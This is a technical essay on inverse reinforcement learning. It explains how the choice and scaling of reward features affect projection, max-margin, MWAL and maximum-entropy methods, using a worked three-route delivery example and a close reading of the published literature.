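# Reward features in inverse reinforcement learning: why the choice matters and how far maximum entropy helps

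## How a reward is inferred from features, and four ways the features can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver, a pilot, an animal or a machine. An observer records the agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a good way to act. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

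Researchers study the inverse problem largely because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, in which a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state these weights with confidence. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives a similar example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give the car +1 for every action that brings its speed closer to that of the nearest traffic, but a good merge also requires it to end up a safe distance behind one vehicle and not too close in front of the next. Demonstrations are often easier to get than a complete rule. In one well-known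 application, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded helicopter flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Somebody chose those 24 features. In most early IRL methods, a person lists measurable quantities and the method works out how much each one counts, rather than searching through all conceivable reward functions. If the list is poor, the inferred reward may be poor too, and two different lists can lead the same method to different rewards from the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi hold that some methods are affected by this much more than others, and that methods based on the principle of maximum entropy are affected less. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what is wrong with the list.

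### Rewards, features and the value of a policy

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions from start to end.

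In IRL the observer typically knows all of this except the reward function. The observer has to infer the reward from a set of trajectories produced by a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour was recorded (many papers say "expert").

The common simplification is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum:

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φᵢ is a reward feature, a number computed from the state s and the action a. The designer chose each feature to capture one thing the demonstrator may care about. In the driving case, one feature might be 1 whenever the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The weights w are the unknowns. The span of the features is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. The method cannot return a reward outside the span, whatever the demonstrations are.

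This assumption pays off when one asks how good a policy is. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Abbeel and Ng derive a short expression for it:

value of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·μ(π)

E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The second expression replaces the reward with the weighted sum. The third moves the weights outside the average, which is valid because they are constants and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The remaining average is μ(π), the feature expectations of the policy. It has one number per feature, which is the average total of that feature along a trajectory.

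So a policy's value depends on the policy only through μ. Even in a problem with millions of states, if there are ten features, ten numbers determine the policy's value under every reward in the span. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under all of those rewards, including the demonstrator's true one if it lies in the span. The observer can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights, by finding a policy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's. Requiring this equality is called feature matching. The observer estimates the demonstrator's μ by adding up each feature along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories. With few trajectories, the estimate will be rough.

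Arora and Doshi count the adoption of linear rewards as a milestone for the field. They accept that it limits which rewards a method can infer, but judge that the narrower range is often adequate, which assumes that the features are suitable.

### Three delivery routes

Readers can check the later claims by hand using a small example. A person steers a delivery robot out of a depot along one of three routes. The designer of the learning system records two features for each trip, the number of parcels delivered and the minutes of battery saved.

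| Route | Parcels delivered | Battery minutes saved | True reward | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 40% |

Each route is a complete trajectory, there is no discounting, and a policy amounts to three probabilities, one for each route. The demonstrator's feature expectations are

μ = 0.2·(0, 0) + 0.4·(4, 1) + 0.4·(1, 4) = (2, 2)

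The demonstrator's true reward is the sum of the two features, so the true weights are (1, 1) and the average reward is w·μ = 1·2 + 1·2 = 4.0. Averaging the true rewards over the trips gives the same number, 0.2·0 + 0.4·5 + 0.4·5 = 4.0. The learner has every column of the table except the true reward.

The demonstrator takes route A on one trip in five, even though it earns nothing. The example includes these mistakes because real demonstrators make them. Abbeel and Ng likewise assume an expert who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". A learner that always took route B would average 5 and do better than the demonstrator.

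### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with perfect features, behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and there is always more than one. The reward that is zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every policy equally good. It is therefore consistent with any record of behaviour, so it cannot explain why the demonstrator chose one policy over another.

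The other members of the set can disagree sharply with one another. Suppose the demonstrator had only taken route B. Weights (w₁, w₂) make B at least as good as C when 4w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 4w₂, which simplifies to w₁ ≥ w₂. They make B at least as good as A when 4w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. A wedge of weight vectors meets both conditions, and a record of trips along B can't distinguish between them. The true weights (1, 1) are on the edge of the wedge, with B and C tied. The weights (1, 0) describe someone who cares about parcels and is indifferent to the battery. The weights (1, −2) describe someone who wants the battery drained, and they still put B first, with a reward of 2 against 0 for A and −7 for C.

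More varied behaviour narrows the set of possible weights. If the demonstrator split the trips evenly between B and C and never took A, both routes would have to be optimal, which forces w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0. That leaves only the true weights, their positive multiples, and zero. But the actual record includes A, so all three routes would have to tie, which happens only when the weights are (0, 0). Assuming that the demonstrator acted optimally therefore implies that they cared about neither feature.

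Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards, and usually some tolerance for error. Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention two such rules. One is to prefer rewards that robustly generate the observed behaviour. A stricter one is to require that the observed behaviour be the only optimal behaviour. Methods that seek a margin between the demonstration and alternative behaviours follow this line of thought. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead fitted a probability distribution over behaviour. The choice of rule matters for features because a rule such as "keep the weights small" or "get the feature totals close" measures smallness or closeness in whatever units the designer picked. If the data alone settled the reward, the units could influence it much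 less.

Ambiguity also makes it harder to say when a method has gone wrong. Two learned rewards may look different and recommend the same actions. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every route, doesn't change the ranking of the routes, so the weights (10, 10) guide choices as well as (1, 1). Arora and Doshi conclude that comparing reward functions directly is not useful and discuss several alternatives. One is the inverse learning error, which is the gap between the values of the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. By this standard "always B" and "always C" are equally good, because both are worth 5, even though they never choose the same route. When the demonstrator is fallible, the measure can count an improvement as an error. "Always B" has an error of 1 because it is worth 5 and the demonstrator's policy is worth only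 4.0. The measure also requires knowledge of the true reward, so it is useful in tests but not in practice. A change in features may be harmless if it alters only the weights, but it does real damage when it changes what the learner does and what those actions are worth.

### Four faults in a feature set

The possible faults differ mainly in how they affect the span of the features. The table shows the three routes again, first with the original features and then with four faulty sets. The last column lists the weights that reproduce the true reward exactly, if any exist.

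| Features | A | B | C | Demonstrator's μ | Weights for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: parcels, minutes | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Wrong scale: parcels, seconds | (0, 0) | (4, 60) | (1, 240) | (2, 120) | (1, 1/60) |
| Mixed: parcels, parcels + minutes | (0, 0) | (4, 5) | (1, 5) | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Missing: parcels only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | none |
| Surplus: parcels, minutes, left turns | (0, 0, 3) | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 2, 1.4) | (1, 1, 0) |

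A feature set has the wrong scale when each feature is the right one multiplied by some positive constant, as when battery savings are recorded in seconds instead of minutes. No unit is wrong in itself, but the choice matters if a method treats a difference of 1 in any feature as equally important. Routes B and C differ by three parcels and three minutes, which becomes three parcels and 180 seconds in the new units, so the battery savings will almost entirely determine such a method's result. Normalising the features does not fix their scale. Abbeel and Ng require every feature to lie between 0 and 1, but in this example minutes divided by 10 and minutes divided by 1,000 both meet that requirement, and they differ by a factor of a hundred.

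Features are mixed when they reversibly combine the quantities that matter. In the table, the designer has kept the parcel count but replaced the minutes with a score, parcels plus minutes. Subtracting the parcel count from the score recovers the minutes, so no information is lost, but the learned weights become harder to interpret. The true reward now has weight 0 on parcels, so someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that the demonstrator does not care about parcels.

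Both of these faults are invertible linear changes of the features. The new features are φ′ = Mφ, where M is an invertible square matrix. For a pure change of scale, only the diagonal entries of M are nonzero, and for mixed features some off-diagonal entries are nonzero too. Any reward w·φ in the old features equals w′·φ′ in the new ones, with w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, and any reward in the new features can likewise be written in the old ones. The span, which is the set of available rewards, is therefore unchanged. If a method's answer changes under such a transformation, the answer depends on how the designer wrote the rewards down.

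Mixing features is sure to preserve the true reward only if the mixing can be inverted. Suppose the designer kept only one combined number per route. If that number were parcels minus minutes, the routes would score 0, 3 and −3, and no weight could turn these into the true rewards of 0, 5 and 5. If it were parcels plus minutes, the true rewards could be recovered, but only because the demonstrator happens to value the two equally. Mixing that loses information therefore belongs with missing features.

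A feature is missing when the demonstrator's reward depends on something outside the span of the features. If parcels are the only feature, every reward the learner can express gives B four times the value of C, while the demonstrator values them the same. The true reward is w·φ + ε, and no choice of w makes the leftover term ε vanish. The weight that minimizes the largest error is 2, which scores the routes 0, 8 and 2 and is off by 3 on both B and C. More demonstrations do not help, because the learner cannot express the true reward with this feature alone.

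A surplus feature is one that the demonstrator's reward does not depend on. Here the designer has also counted left turns, to which the demonstrator is indifferent. The true reward is still in the span, with a weight of 0 on the new feature, but the learner is not given that weight. From a single demonstration of a trip along B, it could infer a reward of −1 per left turn and nothing else, since B has no left turns, C has two and A has three. Abbeel and Ng included surplus features in one of their experiments. They divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions, gave the learner one feature per region, and placed a reward in each region with probability 0.1, so most of the features were irrelevant. For comparison, they also ran a version with features only for the regions that had a reward.

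The faults can occur together, and in practice they probably do. A designer who overlooks the battery and counts left turns has one missing feature and one surplus feature. The faults are worth distinguishing because fixing one may not help with another. Division converts seconds back to minutes, but no arithmetic on parcel counts will show how much battery a route saved.

### The claim that maximum entropy helps, and where it comes from

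In a passage about making IRL less sensitive to prior knowledge, Arora and Doshi name six methods whose performance is "highly sensitive to the selection of features". Two are Abbeel and Ng's projection and max-margin methods, which shrink the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the demonstrator's. Maximum margin planning (MMP) looks for weights that make the demonstration beat every alternative by a margin, and LEARCH ("learn to search") extends MMP to nonlinear rewards. MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning) treats the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the reward. MLIRL (maximum likelihood IRL) picks the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

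Arora and Doshi consider two kinds of method less affected than these. One is policy matching, which they call hybrid-IRL. It tunes a reward until the action probabilities it induces are close to the demonstrator's. The other is the whole family of maximum-entropy methods. They argue that both kinds are less affected because they tune distributions over trajectories or policies, and they cite only Neu and Szepesvári's parsing article in support. Its manuscript dates from November 2008, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2009.

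Arora and Doshi seem to use "selection" broadly. Earlier in the survey, they call for features that cover the various facets of the demonstrator's true reward and also tell those facets apart. The first requirement concerns missing features and the second, on a natural reading, mixed ones. They add that the accuracy of IRL is closely tied to the scaling of the correct features, a point they credit to a different paper by Neu and Szepesvári, from 2007. They mention the number of features separately. The survey's claim therefore seems to cover at least three of the four faults.

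The passage in the 2009 article is about one of these problems, the scaling of features. Neu and Szepesvári warn that the projection method can produce "wildly differing reward functions (and policies) depending on the scaling of the features". They credit the observation to Abbeel and Ng and cite their own 2007 paper for further discussion. They then extend the warning to all the other algorithms in the article except policy matching and maximum entropy, which they think avoid the problem because they measure distances between distributions. They do not mention missing features, surplus features or feature selection in general there. Arora and Doshi make a broader but weaker claim in their survey, that a family of methods reduces a problem with the choice of features, whereas Neu and Szepesvári say only that two methods avoid a problem with scaling.

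The list of methods has also grown. Neu and Szepesvári treat five algorithms: projection, MWAL, policy matching, MMP and the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. Max-margin appears only in a footnote, as an algorithm that attempts to minimise the same criterion as MWAL. LEARCH is not among the five, and neither is MLIRL, which appeared in 2011. MLIRL's place on the list of sensitive methods is rather hard to reconcile with the reason Neu and Szepesvári give. It fits action probabilities to the recorded actions, and computes those probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula as policy matching. If comparing distributions protects a method from a change of units, MLIRL should have much the same protection.

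The experiments in the 2009 article do not fill the gap either. Neu and Szepesvári trained programs to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and about 30,000 hours of processor time. They varied the step size, the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights under control) and the amount of training data. They did not set out to vary the features, and they remark that features in parsing are naturally binary, which makes scaling less of an issue. MMP, policy matching and maximum entropy did significantly better than MWAL, projection and the perceptron, an older algorithm that they derive as a relative of MMP. MMP did well even though it is one of the scale-sensitive methods in the warning, so the parsing results are not evidence that maximum entropy copes better with badly chosen features.

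The 2018 preprint of *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi) makes the same broad claim as the published version, so the wording was not a draft slip that later review corrected. Both versions list the same six sensitive methods and the same two exceptions, with the same citation. The journal received the survey in October 2017 and accepted it in March 2021 after revision. In the published text, Arora and Doshi dropped a reference back to their earlier passage on features and changed "policies or trajectories" to "trajectories or policies".

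The broad claim may still be correct. Mixing features, like changing their units, leaves their span unchanged, so the 2009 remark might extend to mixed features. For features that the designer left out or that do not belong, the cited passage is not evidence either way, so the claim needs other support. Both versions of the survey also say that its authors know of no method explicitly aimed at reducing its dependence on feature selection. This is a little surprising, because both describe FIRL, which constructs its own features from simpler ones, and a table in the 2021 version lists it as avoiding manual feature engineering.

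## Projection and max-margin methods: distances that depend on units

The warning about scaling first concerned the two algorithms in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, max-margin and projection. Both search for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's. They alternate between choosing a candidate reward and using ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. They differ only in how they choose the reward.

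Write μₑ for the demonstrator's feature expectations (e for "expert"). In the max-margin version, the learner starts from an arbitrary policy, computes its feature expectations, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. The demonstrator's lead over policy j is w·(μₑ − μⱼ), and t is the smallest of these leads.
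2. If t is no larger than a tolerance ε that the designer chose, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 1.

Step 1 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only μₑ and the other contains the learner's policies. Step 1 requires a quadratic programming solver.

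The projection version does without the solver. It keeps a single running point μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy, and takes as its next weights whatever is still missing:

w = μₑ − μ̄

The learner finds the best policy for these weights and draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations. It then moves μ̄ to the point on the line nearest μₑ, and repeats until the distance between μ̄ and μₑ is at most ε. The points along the line correspond to real behaviour because the learner can mix policies. If it picks one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end, its feature expectations are the weighted average of those policies' feature expectations.

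The guarantee for both versions takes one line. Suppose the final mix π has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, and let w∗ be the true weights. Then

|value of π − value of the demonstrator| = |w∗·(μ(π) − μₑ)| ≤ ‖w∗‖ ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. The equality follows from the value formula w·μ. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because w∗ has length at most 1, which follows from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1.

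Both lengths in the bound depend on the designer's units. If the designer records battery savings in seconds instead of minutes, the battery part of the distance is multiplied by 60 and the true battery weight is divided by 60. The value gap on the left stays the same, because the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on the designer's units. But the algorithm still stops when the distance reaches ε, and the guarantee still assumes that the true weight vector has length at most 1.

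Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) justify that assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* by noting that multiplying the whole reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. This reasoning holds for a single constant applied to the whole reward, but a choice of units multiplies each feature by its own constant.

Zahavy and colleagues also show that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a set of attainable points. Here the function is half the squared Euclidean distance to μₑ, and the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. Each weight vector is the negative gradient of that function, the direction in which the distance falls fastest. That direction depends on how long a step of one parcel is compared with a step of one battery minute.

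### One step along the three routes

Suppose the projection method starts from a policy that always takes route A, so that μ̄ = (0, 0). The demonstrator averages two parcels and two minutes saved, so the first weights are (2, 2). Route B scores 2·4 + 2·1 = 10 and route C scores 2·1 + 2·4 = 10, so they tie. The table repeats this step with the battery savings in other units. One column converts the weights back to reward per parcel and per minute so that they can be compared.

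| Battery unit | B | C | μₑ | First weights | Per parcel, per minute | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-minute | (4, 2) | (1, 8) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 8) | 16 | 34 |
| Minute | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Two minutes | (4, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 8.5 | 4 |

The learner's next policy is route C with half-minute units and route B with two-minute units. The demonstrations are the same in all three rows.

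Halving the unit doubled the battery numbers and quadrupled the battery's weight. To see why, multiply feature i by a constant cᵢ. The demonstrator's average for that feature and the learner's average both grow by cᵢ, so the weight, which is their difference, also grows by cᵢ. The reward then multiplies this weight by the feature itself, which contributes another cᵢ:

reward = Σᵢ cᵢ(μₑ,ᵢ − μ̄ᵢ) · cᵢφᵢ = Σᵢ cᵢ²(μₑ,ᵢ − μ̄ᵢ) φᵢ

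A feature's effective weight in this step therefore grows with the square of its scale. Switching the battery feature from minutes to seconds multiplies its effective weight by 3,600.

Mixed features follow the same rule in matrix form. If the new features are Mφ, the effective weights in the old features are MᵀM(μₑ − μ̄). These stay the same only if MᵀM is the identity, as it is for a rotation. The mixed set from the earlier table, with parcels and a combined score of parcels plus minutes, changes the effective weights from (2, 2) to (6, 4). Route B then scores 28 and route C scores 22, so they no longer tie, even though no unit has changed and both feature sets have the same span.

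The designer can't know which scale makes the first guess right without knowing the true weights, which the method is supposed to find. In the routes, minutes happen to be right because the demonstrator values a parcel and a minute equally. For a demonstrator with the same averages who valued a minute four times as much as a parcel, half-minutes would be right, since (2, 8) is proportional to (1, 4).

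The units also affect when the algorithm stops. If the projection method continues with ε = 1 and two-minute units, the learner mixes A and B in proportions of about 48% and 52%. This leaves a distance of 0.74, which is below ε, so the learner stops. That mix is worth about 2.6 under the true reward, against the demonstrator's 4.0. With minutes, the distance after the same number of steps is 1.46 (if the learner settles the tie in favour of B), so the learner goes on to add route C and stops with a policy worth about 3.75.

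The shortfall of 1.4 in the first case is larger than ε but doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the true weights have length 1. In two-minute units they are (1, 2), whose length is about 2.24. Dividing the whole reward by 2.24 would satisfy the assumption, but a tolerance of 1 would then allow a loss of 2.24 in the original reward. A designer who doesn't know the true weights can't calculate this conversion factor.

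### A ratio with no lower limit

Neu and Szepesvári's *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007) contains a general version of the problem, and they write that this observation led them to their own algorithm, policy matching. They take two features with equal true weights of √2/2. The learner matches the demonstrator exactly on the second feature and falls short by ε on the first, where the demonstrator's total is 0. The distance is therefore ε, and the algorithm may stop. (They print the learner's second total as 0, which looks like a slip, since their formula requires it to equal the demonstrator's.)

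Now suppose that the features in the true reward are λ₁ and λ₂ times as large as the ones the algorithm used. The demonstrator earns (√2/2)λ₂μₑ,₂, and the learner earns (√2/2)λ₁ε less. Dividing one by the other gives

learner's value / demonstrator's value = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/μₑ,₂

With ε = 0.1 and μₑ,₂ = 1, the learner earns 90% of the demonstrator's reward when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. It earns nothing when λ₁ is ten times λ₂, and when λ₁ is a hundred times λ₂, the ratio of its reward to the demonstrator's is −9. This ratio falls without bound as λ₁/λ₂ grows, although the distance the algorithm measures stays at 0.1.

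The example requires a learner with a negative feature total, which Abbeel and Ng's restriction of features to the range 0 to 1 would rule out. The same formula follows without a negative total if the first feature counts collisions and has a negative true weight. The demonstrator then has no collisions, and the learner has ε on average.

Neu and Szepesvári conclude that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only when the algorithm's scaling matches the true one. This seems too strong. If the rescaled reward is divided by a constant so that its weights have length 1, the learner is never more than ε behind the demonstrator, as the theorem promises. The ratio collapses because the demonstrator's own value shrinks towards zero while the permitted loss doesn't. The ratio is also an unreliable measure here, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward changes it without changing which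 policy is best. The example does show that ε alone is a poor guide to how good the learned policy is. A distance of 0.1 can matter very little or a great deal, depending on which feature it falls in and how much the demonstrator cares about that feature.

### What an exact match protects

However, an exact match does not depend on units. If M is invertible, Mμ(π) = Mμₑ exactly when μ(π) = μₑ, so a policy that matches the demonstrator in minutes also matches in seconds. In the delivery example, the max-margin method finds all three routes whichever of the three units the designer uses. The only mix of these routes that averages two parcels and two minutes is 20% A, 40% B and 40% C, so every designer gets the same policy.

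In larger problems, several policies can share the same feature expectations, an ambiguity that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. The units might then influence which of these policies the algorithm reaches, but these policies all have the same value if the true reward is in the span of the features.

Feature scale therefore causes problems when the match is inexact, or when the designer uses something other than the matching mix. The plainest case is stopping early, where better optimisation can reduce the problem. Zahavy and colleagues modified the projection method so that it can also take weight away from unhelpful policies. The number of steps needed to reach a distance of ε then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the standard analysis of the original method. In a 5-by-5 grid world and a car simulator, their version got closer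 to the demonstrator in the same number of iterations. A designer who can reach a very small ε has less reason to worry about its units. However, the speed still depends on the geometry of the attainable feature expectations, which changes with the features.

More iterations do not help when no policy matches the target. The learner has only an estimate of μₑ from a limited number of trajectories, and in a random environment that estimate may be slightly better or worse than any policy can achieve on average. The algorithm then approaches the nearest attainable point, which depends on the units. Suppose luck on the recorded trips raised the demonstrator's apparent average to (3, 3), which no mix of the routes can reach. The nearest mix takes route B 50% of the time if the designer counts in minutes, 40% if in half-minutes and 60% if in two-minute units, and takes route C the rest of the time.

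Many users also do not want a mix. Abbeel and Ng suggest finishing either by computing the mix closest to the demonstrator or by having the designer inspect the policies on the list and pick an acceptable one. In their driving experiments, they ran 30 iterations and picked by inspection. When Neu and Szepesvári adapted the projection method to parsing in their 2009 article, they dropped the mixing step because they wanted a parser that always returns the same analysis of a sentence. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), presents a version of the max-margin algorithm that returns the single policy that best matches the demonstrator's features, along with the last weight vector.

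Choosing a single policy makes the result depend on the units again. If "best" means the smallest Euclidean distance from the demonstrator, routes B and C tie at 2.24 in minutes. In half-minutes B is closer (2.83 against 4.12), and in two-minute units C is closer (1.41 against 2.06). This reverses the preference in the first step because route C saves more battery than the demonstrator did on average, and small units magnify the overshoot.

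For the demonstrator in the example, the choice between B and C makes no difference, since both are worth 5. But the same record could have come from someone with true weights (1, 3), whose average would be 8. For that person B is worth 7 and C is worth 13, so whether the learner does worse or much better than the demonstrator depends on the units. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that at least one policy on the list is nearly as good as the demonstrator's, but which one depends on the true weights, which is why a human inspects the list.

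The last weight vector is an even poorer guide. In the routes example, the max-margin method ends with an exact match, so no weights put the demonstrator ahead of all three routes. The solver in step 1 then returns (0, 0), and the textbook version would return a reward that is the same for every route. The projection method's weights are not estimates of the reward either. If we count in minutes and again settle the first tie in favour of B, the method produces (2, 2), then (−0.35, 1.41), then (0.18, 0.07). The second vector shows only that the mix so far contains slightly too many parcels and too little saved battery, but as a reward it would describe someone who dislikes delivering parcels.

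Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and that its performance depends only on matching the feature expectations. In their driving experiment, the algorithm imitated five styles from two minutes of demonstration each, and they judged that the resulting weights "generally make intuitive sense". One style was meant to avoid collisions above all, then to prefer the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. Its weights were −0.0767 for collisions and 0.0318, 0.0078 and 0.0077 for the right, middle and left lanes. The middle and left weights are almost equal, although the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane. The features indicated the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, so they shared a natural scale, which probably helped the weights make sense.

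Abbeel and Ng's requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 does not fix their scale, since it allows both minutes divided by 10 and minutes divided by 1,000. The battery's effective weights in those two cases differ by a factor of 10,000 under the square rule. A stricter convention would rescale every feature to span the whole range, so that two designers would at least agree on the scale. But a feature's range reflects what the environment makes possible, and there is no reason for it to track how much the demonstrator cares about that feature.

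### The 2007 grid-world experiment

Neu and Szepesvári compared the max-margin method with policy matching, whose optimum does not depend on the features' units because it compares action probabilities. They used a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent tries to move in one of four directions and succeeds 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five more or less random features, with the true weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner saw 10 trajectories of 100 steps each from an optimal policy.

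They ran the methods with the original features and two altered versions. For the first, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1, which rescales and mixes them but leaves the true reward in their span. For the second, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so the true reward was no longer guaranteed to be in the span.

The error was the squared difference between the learned and the demonstrated action probabilities, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state. The table gives the mean error, with the reported deviation in brackets. Policy matching appears three times, once for each way of adjusting its weights: plain gradient steps, natural gradient steps (which measure a step by how much it changes the policy) and RPROP, which adapts its step sizes as it runs.

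| Features | Max-margin | Policy matching, natural gradients | Policy matching, RPROP | Policy matching, plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0011 (0.0068) |
| Linearly transformed | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0 (0) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0256 (0.0237) |
| Perturbed with noise | 0.2473 (0.3007) | 0.0163 (0.0165) | 0.0197 (0.0179) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |

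Neu and Szepesvári concluded that max-margin "suffers badly" from the linear transformation, while natural gradients and RPROP are little affected. The mean errors support the claim about natural gradients and RPROP better than the claim about max-margin. Max-margin's mean error rose by about half, from 0.0473 to 0.0702, but this increase of 0.023 is small next to its deviation on the original features, which was 0.15, or three times the mean. A few bad runs may well have dominated that mean. Max-margin was also the worst of the four methods on the original features, so some of its disadvantage must have a cause other than the transformation.

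The plain-gradient column is more surprising. This version of policy matching compares distributions just as the natural-gradient version does, yet its error grew more than twentyfold under the same transformation, from 0.0011 to 0.0256, an absolute increase about as large as max-margin's. Neu and Szepesvári report that plain gradient descent slowed down but eventually converged to good solutions. The explanation is the same as for the projection method: a plain gradient step in rescaled weights changes the effective weights in proportion to the square of the scale. Comparing distributions makes the objective independent of units, but the steps still depend on them, which can affect the result if learning stops after a fixed number of steps. Natural gradients are designed to make the steps independent of units too. The zero in the natural-gradient column is a little odd, because a method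 unaffected by units should do equally well in the first two rows. Different runs or step sizes may account for it, but the article gives no explanation.

The noisy features hurt max-margin and plain gradients far more than any linear change did, though here too the deviations were larger than the means. Unlike a change of units, noise discards information about the reward.

Neu and Szepesvári gave max-margin credit for its best policy out of 100 iterations, which they acknowledge biases the result in its favour. But their score is very nearly the quantity that policy matching minimises, whereas max-margin is designed to achieve equal value and may choose different actions that are just as good. They also scored a single policy instead of the mix to which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, so they tested the algorithm in a way that probably made units matter. They implemented the projection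 method too, but left it out of the results because they found it less reliable and less efficient with data. Abbeel and Ng had found that it converged slightly faster than max-margin in their own grid world.

The comparison did not include maximum entropy, because Ziebart and colleagues published their method a year later. The experiment is therefore direct evidence only about policy matching. It somewhat supports the claim that max-margin is sensitive to a linear change of features, though noise in the results makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

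### MWAL: the same dependence in a game

MWAL, the multiplicative weights algorithm that Arora and Doshi also list as sensitive, comes from Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They objected that a learner who matches a poor demonstrator will be equally poor. In their version, the learner plays a game against an adversary. The learner chooses a mix of policies ψ, the adversary chooses the weights, and the learner wants to beat the demonstrator by as much as possible in the worst case:

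maximise over ψ the minimum over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μₑ]

The adversary's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether higher or lower values of each feature are better. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) also attributes the difference from Abbeel and Ng's method to the set of weights that the designer allows.

The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the policy's lead over the demonstrator on that feature grows. Features on which the learner lags therefore gain influence in the next round. At the end, the learner mixes the policies from all rounds equally. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrator, up to a small error, and may do better.

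In Syed and Schapire's car simulator, MWAL did much better than the projection method. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this behavior faithfully, with 2.23 collisions per second, while MWAL drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

The adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member. Finding the smallest lead means comparing parcels with minutes, so the answer depends on the units. When time is measured in minutes, the best mix uses B and C half the time each and leads the demonstrator by 0.5 on both features. With half-minutes, B's share rises to 56%, and with two-minute units it falls to 44%. These are exact solutions of the game, so running the algorithm for longer would not remove the difference.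 The projection method could be defended on the grounds that a perfect match is the same in all units, but that defense doesn't apply when the learner is trying to do better than match.

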